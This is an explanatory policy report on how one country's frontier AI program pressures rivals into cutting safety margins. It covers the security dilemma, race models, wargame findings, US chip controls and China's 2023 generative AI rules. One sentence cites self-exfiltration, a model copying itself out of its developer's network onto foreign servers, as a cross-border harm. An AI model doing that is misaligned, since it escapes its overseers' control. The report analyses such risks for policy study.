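# How one country's AI program puts race pressure on rival countries, and who is responsible for it

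## What does it mean for one country's AI program to put pressure on another?

When one country announces a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) model, a rival government may fear falling behind and shorten a safety test its own developers must pass, or drop a rule that slows them down. That government might never have made the change without the announcement, even though nobody in the first country ordered it and many people there would have preferred the test to stay as it was.

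One country's AI push puts race pressure on a rival when it gives the rival more reason to hurry, take risks, or treat AI as a matter of national security. The worry is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the programs that build them. The United States and China run the leading programs, and either can be the country that pushes or the rival that responds.

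The most direct result is a smaller safety margin. A safety margin is the testing, delay, safeguards and rules that a developer or government keeps even though dropping them would be faster. A regulator reduces it, for example, by cutting a required test from three months to three weeks. Competition between companies already has this effect. The policy researcher Miles Brundage reported in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He granted that better-organized testing explains part of the speed-up, but doubted that it explains all of it, because developers kept releasing models with faults that they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic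 and Google DeepMind also each reserve the right in their written safety policies to relax safeguards if competitors do. All of this evidence concerns companies, so we can infer little from it about how strongly competition between governments reduces safety margins.

Pressure can also lead a country to accelerate its AI program by committing more money, staff or computing power, sooner than planned. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The paper defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

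The remaining outcome is securitization. A government securitizes a matter when it treats it as a threat to national security, so that secrecy, state control or emergency measures seem justified. According to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026), both governments were tightening control of frontier AI by July 2026. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. The proposal targets transfers of the underlying technology, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). Securitization tends to move decisions out of public view, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the safety margin, because a state that takes control of a technology may add checks as well as remove them.

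### An effect that passes through a choice

Some harms from AI cross a border without any decision by the government on the other side. Criminals in one country might use AI agents to attack hospital computers in another. A model might copy itself out of its developer's network, which researchers call self-exfiltration, and start running on foreign servers. The government on the receiving end can defend itself well or badly, but the damage can happen before it adopts any policy. Race pressure, by contrast, does harm through the rival government's own decisions. An announcement from a foreign AI program reduces that government's safety margin only if it weakens its tests or rules in response.

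Direct harm and pressure can occur together. If a government suffers an AI-run cyberattack and rushes out a defensive system without testing it properly, the attack's damage is direct harm, while the inadequate testing is a result of pressure.

The difference matters for both evidence and blame. Investigators can often trace an intrusion through computer logs, but a government has several reasons for a decision, and a minister may cite a foreign threat to justify a step he wanted anyway. The rival's government is also what philosophers and lawyers call an intervening agent, someone whose free decision comes between a first act and its result. People usually hold such an agent at least partly responsible.

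### The security dilemma

A country can alarm its neighbors without meaning to. Herz (1950) called this the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He started from the fact that states, like earlier groups, live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack or domination and gathers power to protect itself. That power makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues because no group ever feels entirely safe.

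In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) developed this into a theory of when the problem is severe and when it is mild. He observed that people within a country can usually protect themselves without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows, but states often cannot. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

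Jervis argues that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but otherwise it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Game theorists have since built this logic into formal models of AI races.

Jervis then asked whether attack has the advantage over defense, by which he meant that taking an enemy's territory is easier than holding one's own. The answer depends partly on cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 cents of defense cancels a dollar of attack. If one state adds $100 of arms, its neighbor restores its own safety with $50, the first state answers with $25, and the shrinking responses eventually total another $100. If canceling a dollar of attack instead takes more than a dollar, each response is larger than the one before, and the race has no natural stopping point. When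 attack has the advantage, each side also has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Jervis's other condition is whether states can tell offensive means from defensive ones. Forts with fixed guns, for example, cannot invade anybody. Where states can tell the difference, they can protect themselves without frightening others, peaceful states can recognize one another, and aggressors can be identified by the weapons they buy. Negotiators between the world wars spent a great deal of time trying to define the distinction. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis was less pessimistic, but he accepted that in many cases nobody can tell.

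Putting the two conditions together gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive means look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but states can often find compatible ways to be secure |
| **Offensive and defensive means differ visibly** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

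Jervis thought most of history came closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left because statesmen mistakenly believed that attack had the advantage, and they set their arms budgets and mobilization plans accordingly. That belief about technology was enough to make the dilemma severe, even though trenches and machine guns turned out to favor the defense.

### Where AI falls

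Jervis's condition about whether offensive and defensive means can be told apart is the easier one to apply, because AI models serve defense, attack and commerce alike. Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, are cheap to convert from civilian to military use. A model that helps with medical diagnosis can help with battlefield triage, one that answers customers' questions can be used on intelligence reports, and the computing power behind a climate simulation can support military planning. Outsiders therefore learn little about a program's purpose from what they see. Hickey rated the chance of separating civilian from military purposes as low for training data and very low for algorithms, and considered computing power the most promising place to look.

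Jervis noted that new transport links alarmed neighboring states more when they had no commercial value, because only a military purpose could then explain them. Frontier AI has enormous commercial value, so almost every data center has a commercial explanation. This makes any one data center less alarming than a missile silo, but it also means that a rival gets no clear warning if the purpose changes to a military one.

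Whether AI favors attack is much less certain. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance unclear and contentious. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking about the overall balance is useful, since "balance" can refer to the extent of damage, vulnerability or difficulty, and suggests asking which way AI shifts it instead. The fears that Rendall and colleagues collect include AI-designed biological weapons and AI that could find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the fear about submarines and launchers is overdone, because defenders can use decoys, move at random and disconnect their systems from networks, and no attacker could rehearse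 a disarming strike under real conditions.

For race pressure, though, the advantage of being first may matter more than the advantage of attack. An early lead in AI could help a country build still better AI, and this feedback loop could quickly upset the balance of power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that other states would then have reason to pre-empt the leader, or to take risks in rushing to start a loop of their own. Nobody has shown that leads will compound like this, and some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But governments that believe it will feel that they must not come second, and the experience of 1914 suggests that the belief could do much of the damage by itself. This is also why the dispute over whether the United States and China are in an "arms race" matters less than it seems to.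 *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out that the rivalry can be a security dilemma even if it falls short of an arms race.

In an essay in the same volume, Sarah Kreps draws on Jervis to argue that if uncertainty about the other side drives the dilemma, the dangerous time is the long, unclear period before AGI arrives. A faster advance would shorten that period, so on this view a country that pushes ahead might lower the pressure. Her argument requires a fair amount of openness, such as published evaluations and visible computing use, so that rivals can follow one another's progress. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy instead. If they are right, a faster advance would remove the openness her argument requires.

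### Fear or ambition

All this assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, an assumption the spiral view makes explicit. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes that view as explaining how states that seek only security can still fuel competition and damage their relations. The deterrence view assumes that the rival wants dominance. On this view, the rival will race whatever the first country does, and a country that holds back only gives it an opportunity to get ahead.

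The two views lead to opposite policies. People who believe in spirals favor reassurance, which means taking steps to convince a rival that it can slow down without being exploited, while people who believe in deterrence favor building a lead and showing resolve. Jervis saw that statesmen can err in either direction. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance. Anyone who reasons this way will take a frightened rival's objections as proof that it plans aggression. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

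People disagree about AI in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an influential American advocate of racing, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it to work on safety when the time came. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan requires China to do nothing while it loses, and Washington to care about safety once it has won. They think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing a race.

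Chinese reactions in September 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether fear or ambition drives a country's AI program. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a worldwide pacing of frontier AI that would need China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and called AI a "core sovereignty capability." *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cited Chinese experts who held that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both aim to contain China. China may fear the United States so much that it sees even a proposal for restraint as a trap, or it may simply want the technology and be unwilling to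 bargain it away. One analyst and one state outlet are too little evidence to choose between these explanations, and both may be partly true.

### What the pressure costs, and whom

In economic terms, the pressure looks like an externality, which is an effect of one party's activity on others that the party neither pays for nor takes into account. Factory smoke is the textbook example. A country that pushes ahead in AI weighs its own gains against its own costs. It has little reason to count the added danger when its rival starts to hurry, although an accident in the rival's laboratory could hurt third countries and the first country itself. The comparison with smoke is imperfect because the rival's government could have refused to hurry, whereas a factory's neighbors don't consent to its smoke. Also, part of the rival's loss is only a loss of relative standing, which economists call a positional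 externality and which ordinary competition causes all the time.

The induced share of a rival's response is the part that would disappear if the first country had not pushed, and its size is a question of fact. The rest is the rival's own drive, which comes from its own aims, economy and politics. Beijing's proposed export controls could belong to either, since a government may restrict technology because it feels threatened or because it wants to keep something valuable at home. The same uncertainty applies to the nuclear programs of the Cold War.

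The other question, who is responsible for the induced share, is an old one. Metternich, Austria's chief minister after the Napoleonic Wars, justified supervising the politics of the Italian states with an argument that Jervis reproduces: a false step at home may disturb a neighbor's peace, such a disturbance amounts to interference, and so the great powers have a duty to prevent it. British leaders rejected this doctrine, which would let a strong state oversee almost anything a weaker one did within its own borders. Its premise is harder to reject, because what a country does at home can make another country less safe, and someone has to decide when that gives the other country a claim.

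## When does a rival's advance make it rational to take more risk?

A country has a stronger claim against a rival whose AI push gave it a real reason to hurry than against one whose push only gave it an excuse. Game theorists study such reasons with simplified models in which each player picks its best response, the option that serves it best given what the others do. When every player is making its best response, none can gain by changing course alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium, and it can leave everyone worse off than they might have been.

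Models like these can show when taking more risk is sensible for a country that wants both to win and to avoid a catastrophe, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and some maximum. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winning team that chose a safety level of 0.8 has a one-in-five chance of causing one.

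A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1.

Enmity toward a rival can make the risk worth taking. If a government is sure to lose to a perfectly careful rival, but could be sure of winning by accepting some risk of disaster, its payoff from losing is 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. Its expected payoff from gambling is 1 minus the risk of disaster. With e = 0.3, it should therefore accept any risk below 30%. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a future race might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. The warning recalls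 the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red." Taken literally, that phrase ranks losing below disaster, which puts e above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out. But a government could accept a double-digit risk with far less enmity than that.

How much risk the teams take in equilibrium depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** All the teams choose the same safety level, and it is relatively high. A team with no idea where it stands can't tell whether a shortcut would win the race or only endanger a victory it already had.
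- **Each team knows only its own capability.** With two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + e, up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk, while strong ones expect to win anyway and can afford to be careful.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, again up to 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3. The runner-up could overtake it only by dropping to zero safety, which would make victory worthless. If the lead had been 0.8, the leader could have chosen 0.8.

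The last case shows that a laggard's advance can put pressure on a leader. As the laggard closes the gap, the leader's best response is to give up safety, even though it stays ahead throughout.

For two teams with enmity e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge made the race more dangerous, and they called this effect an information hazard.

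### Adding luck

In that model the best score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the same payoffs but modeled a race between two states in which the better performer is only more likely to win. The size of that advantage depends on what they call decisiveness. If decisiveness is zero, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does, so neither gains by sacrificing safety. If it is extremely high, the smallest lead in performance decides the race, as in the earlier model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

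The model's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have made it hurry more at any level of decisiveness.

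Luck also affects whether open information makes a race more dangerous. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is more dangerous than secrecy when the race is highly decisive, but safer at lower levels of decisiveness.

Two episodes from 1957 bear on this question. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite program. Soviet boasts about long-range missiles, by contrast, came without proof. Nikita Khrushchev declared that factories were turning missiles out "like sausages," and the U.S. Air Force believed that its own country was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961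 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The missile case is good evidence that a state will speed up if it believes it is behind, but weaker evidence about safety margins, because a state can build more missiles without building them less carefully.

### Copying what works

Governments sometimes copy whatever seems to be working instead of calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this behavior. Players race through many rounds. Careful players give up some of their payoff each round, while careless ones give up nothing and move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own winnings. A third group starts out careful and then copies its opponent's previous move. Strategies that earn more spread through the population.

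Suppose that careless players move 1.5 times as fast and that the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. If everyone is careless and no setback occurs, the players split the prize sooner and earn 1.5 times as much per round. The group therefore does better if everyone is careful when the chance of a setback exceeds one third. But a careless player who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads unless the chance of a setback exceeds about 78%. Between those two figures, the players end up careless even though they would all do better by being careful. In general, if careless players are v times as fast, this range runs from 1 − 1/v to 1 − 1/(3v).

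Below one third, carelessness is also better for the group, so requiring everyone to be careful would reduce the group's welfare. That conclusion depends on counting only the players' own gains and losses, not those of third countries. When the race is long and income earned during it matters more, careful players do much better.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that carelessness also becomes less common when a few players have many more competitors than the rest. This gives little reason to expect the same in a race that two countries dominate.

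### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and don't estimate anything about a real country. Country A pushes ahead and country B has to decide how to respond. A's safety is fixed at s_A = 0.6, B chooses its own safety s_B, and d is B's capability minus A's. B wins with probability

w = 1/2 + (d + s_A − s_B)/2

If the two countries are equally capable and equally careful, each has an even chance. B gains five percentage points for every 0.1 it adds to its capability or cuts from its safety. Its payoff is

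w·s_B + (1 − w)·s_A·(1 − e)

where e is how much B minds A winning. More safety makes a victory by B less likely to end in catastrophe, but it also makes that victory less likely. B does best where these two effects balance:

s_B = (1 + d + (2 − e)·s_A)/2, up to a maximum of 1

Now let e = 1, and suppose that a push by A moves d from 0 to −0.4.

| | B's safety | B's chance of winning | Total risk of catastrophe | B's payoff |
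|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0.8 | 40% | 32% | 0.32 |
| After the push, B makes its best response | 0.6 | 30% | 40% | 0.18 |
| After the push, B keeps its old safety | 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 0.16 |

The push raises the risk of catastrophe, which everyone shares, by eight percentage points. Four of these would have come even if B had changed nothing, because A is the less careful country and now wins more often. The other four come about because B responds by cutting its safety. B loses a lot from the push whatever it does, and cutting its safety recovers only 0.02 of that loss.

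When enmity is low (e = 0), B's safety only falls from 1 to 0.9. This cut lowers the total risk after the push from 36% to 35.5%, because B is still much more careful than A and wins somewhat more often by moving a little faster. A smaller safety margin therefore doesn't always mean that a country has become more reckless about the common danger.

B's best response also depends on A's safety. When e = 1, B adds 0.05 to its safety for every 0.1 that A adds. A therefore puts less pressure on B if it advances while becoming safer than if it advances by cutting safety.

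### Does a laggard gamble or give up?

In the worked example, B takes more risk the further it falls behind. This result comes from the formula for winning, in which a shortcut improves the odds by the same amount however far ahead A is. Models with other assumptions give different results.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a highly decisive race in which both states know their relative positions. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, and the laggard's equals (1 − e) times the leader's. The laggard is always less careful than the leader, but for any e below 1, both become more careful as the gap widens, until the leader reaches full safety. A small shortcut can't close a large gap in such a race, so taking one gains little.

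*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, falls between these positions. In its model, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. A laggard that is very hostile and fairly close behind cuts corners on safety. Whether a wide gap is more dangerous than a close race therefore depends on how hostile the two sides are.

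Experiments with people give some support to the idea that players who fall behind take more risks. In one game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each player chooses every round between developing safely, which moves them one step at a cost, and developing unsafely, which moves them one and a half steps but adds to the chance of a setback later. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize or tied leaders share it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people play it. Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held up. Players didn't behave significantly differently when the maximum chance of a setback was 60% rather than 90%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Their choices depended on how the game had gone so far, including whether the opponent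 had taken risks and whether the player was behind.

The effect of falling behind wasn't a registered prediction, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The setback in this game also hits only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hit everyone. Still, the players' indifference to the size of the risk is hard to reconcile with models in which players weigh it exactly. Language models are no substitute for human players here, since *Humans Are More Diverse* found that the language models adopt more extreme policies in the same game.

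Despite their apparent differences, the models agree that falling behind makes extra risk rational when losing would be very bad and a shortcut still offers a real chance of winning. A country that can't tell how far behind it is may take that risk even when it can no longer win. A huge, visible lead might therefore discourage a rival from taking more risk, while a modest or uncertain lead would encourage it. Because the models measure capability in arbitrary units, they can't be used to determine how large a lead the United States or China would need before the other gave up.

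### When stopping serves a country's own interest

In all the models described so far, a catastrophe is no worse than losing everything the winner would have gained. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. It models two states that can each pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses causes none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both sides suffer harm of size C, which can be larger than 1.

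Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), the states are equally capable, and the outcome depends mostly on capability. Their formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by matching the other. Both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone.
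- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A moratorium can therefore serve a state's own interest, even if the state has no concern for the rest of the world. Roussel and colleagues call the middle case a world of trust, because the outcome depends on whether each side believes that the other will pause. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable makes pausing easier, and doubling that uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

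A rival's lead can make a state race when it would otherwise have joined a pause. Let C be 2, so that two equal states would match each other, and suppose that one pulls ahead until it would win 90% of the time at equal levels of safety. If the leader then pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 10% to about 33% by racing. The laggard now does best by racing whatever the leader does, and the leader does best by pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of subversion.

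The result shows that a moratorium is possible in principle, but not that the world is close to one. In the formulas a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" means something like finishing slowly and safely, a milder demand than an open-ended ban. The result also depends on the cost C, which nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of it is rising, and point to expert statements, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show that either government puts the cost above the threshold. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

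*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. Advocates tend to picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a country can't treat its rival's behavior as fixed when it decides whether to race.

Secrecy makes a mutual pause harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that could agree to pace their research because they all face the same risk of disaster. A firm's rivals see its new capabilities only when it deploys them. The longer deployment takes, the bigger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. The same reasoning should apply to states, which can hide a program for longer than most companies.

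### What happened when people played the race

Role-playing exercises allow moves that the formal models leave out, such as theft, threats and war. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and reported on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Players usually formed four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort, and they could keep some actions secret. A typical session had 8 to 12 players. Players across the sessions included university students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions had some players with expert knowledge of the field.

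Some patterns came up again and again:

- Teams used cyberattacks widely to steal research, and theft late in the game could upset the whole race.
- Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments and often neglected it in their own plans.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI.
- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and players commonly broke it.
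- No team delayed the final deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some players did pause at an earlier stage, and the facilitators thought this often led to better endings.

The most useful finding about race pressure is that the side that was behind launched attacks. In the formal models, which leave out this option, a laggard can only cut its own safety or accept defeat. A leader that expects its rival to give up quietly should consider the possibility of an attack.

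The exercise is weak evidence about how governments behave, though. Its designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and deliberately made technology advance faster than they expected in reality. One of their aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They also ran the game, decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions, and wrote the report. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied on client reports and memory for the rest.

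The players were also a narrow group. Most were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and many came from circles that already worried about AI. The facilitators noticed that players portraying China took safety at least as seriously as those portraying the United States, but this is better evidence of how such people imagine Chinese leaders than of what those leaders are like. A player who orders an attack in the last turn also suffers no consequences, while a real head of government would face generals, voters or party rivals, and perhaps a war.

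### What the models assume

The formal models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since a governing party in the United States also competes for re-election every four years and may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win. And if two American developers cut their testing because they fear each other, anyone using a model with only two countries in it will wrongly attribute the cut to China. The models can therefore explain why a foreign push might reduce a safety margin, but they can't measure how much of any actual reduction it caused.

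Models of the race also tend to assume that it ends when one country wins. In reality, a country that comes second may carry on and build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's choices also affect the risk of disaster, and found that both sides took less care, because each had less control over the total risk and so gained less from its own caution. On the other hand, if coming second still brings most of the benefits, a country has less reason to take risks to come first. In the role-playing games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn.

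In most of the models, capability is given and a country chooses only how much safety to give up for speed. They are of little use for studying a government that responds by spending more, which is the subject of Lewis Fry Richardson's older equations for arms races.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the risks. In the models, a state that picks a safety level of 0.8 knows it faces a 20% chance of disaster if it wins. No AI developer can put such a number on its own system. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of researchers, which they warn are very uncertain. Two governments could reach estimates ten times apart from the same evidence, and the one that most wants to win has a motive to believe the lower figure. Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system the way the Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether a bomb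 would ignite the atmosphere, and even they had Teller and some of his colleagues still worried until after the test.

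## How have American AI advances and restrictions changed Chinese policy?

Chinese officials rarely name an American AI model as the reason for a policy. Judging whether an American action caused a Chinese response therefore means looking at when the response came, what officials said about it, what China was already doing, and whether China changed course once the pressure eased.

American companies put pressure on China by announcing models that Chinese developers can't yet match, and the U.S. government does so by restricting what China can buy or use. Either act would widen the gap between country A and country B in the worked example above. But a restriction does this by holding B back, so it can slow China's AI program while giving China a stronger reason to fund it.

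### Chip controls and self-reliance

On October 7, 2022, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. U.S. officials argued that China would use them to build weapons and strengthen its surveillance. In October 2023 the department extended the controls to two chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the original limits, and in December 2024 to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

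China filed a complaint about American export controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. One day after the new American controls of December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The timing leaves little doubt that the controls prompted the ban, but banning mineral exports doesn't make Chinese AI develop any faster or less safely.

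China's spending on domestic chips matters more to the race, but its cause is harder to establish. China set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, its second in 2019 with 204 billion, and its third in May 2024 with 344 billion (about $47 billion). It was therefore funding chip independence long before the American controls of 2022. If the third fund had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, so the new controls might account for roughly an eighth of its actual size. This estimate is very crude because it relies on only two earlier funds. The second also came a few months after Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from American suppliers, so American pressure may have helped to enlarge that fund too.

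In April 2025, Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it let them resume. The Chinese internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that China's interest in making its own chips didn't come only from being unable to buy American ones. Beijing may have wanted a domestic industry all along, or it may have concluded that the United States could cut off sales again. If it was the second reason, the part of China's effort that American pressure caused can continue after the pressure ends.

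JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) traces China's wider ambition to a 2017 plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. China's latest five-year plan prioritizes self-reliance in chips and computing power. The effort has had some success, since DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. American controls probably explain much of the chip program's urgency, and why Chinese companies settle for domestic chips when they would once have chosen Nvidia's, but they don't explain why the program exists.

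The United States most recently tightened its chip export rules on November 16, 2026. The Commerce Department now requires licenses for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. According to ChinaTechNews's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centers anywhere in the world also need a license to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Washington wanted to stop those companies from using chips abroad that they couldn't import.

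The worry about diversion seems to have some basis. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026*, a transcript from China's Foreign Ministry, a reporter cited a senior American lawmaker as saying that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged that some of the company's chips had reached China through diversion. Mao said she was not familiar with the details.

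Beijing called the November rule economic coercion. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, the state-run Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a countermeasure. Beijing had a reason to hold back, because President Trump was due in Shenzhen within hours for a summit where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

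Guo returned to the subject after the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 4, 2026*, he condemned the abuse of export controls and an "iron curtain" of technology, and presented the vote as support for developing countries. In public, Beijing objects to the controls as unfair and doesn't mention any need to hurry. That may be what its leaders think, but if they felt they were losing a race, they would also have good reason not to say so.

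### ChatGPT and the 2023 rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The final rules, published on July 13, were much less strict.

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Development and use of generative AI to serve the public in China | Public services only, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
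| **Accuracy of output** | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| **Training data** | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| **Forbidden output** | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must remove the content, correct the model and report the matter, with no three-month limit |
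| **Security assessment** | Every provider, before serving the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people |
| **Fines** | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fine of its own; existing laws apply |

Several things suggest that China softened the rules partly because it feared falling behind. On April 28, 17 days after the draft came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing general AI and to create an environment for innovation, while guarding against risks. The internet regulator published the draft alone but issued the final text with six other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the ministries for science and industry. The agencies added a principle that gives development and security equal weight. In the final text, issued nine months after the American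 controls, they also added chips to the draft's list of basic technologies in which China should innovate independently.

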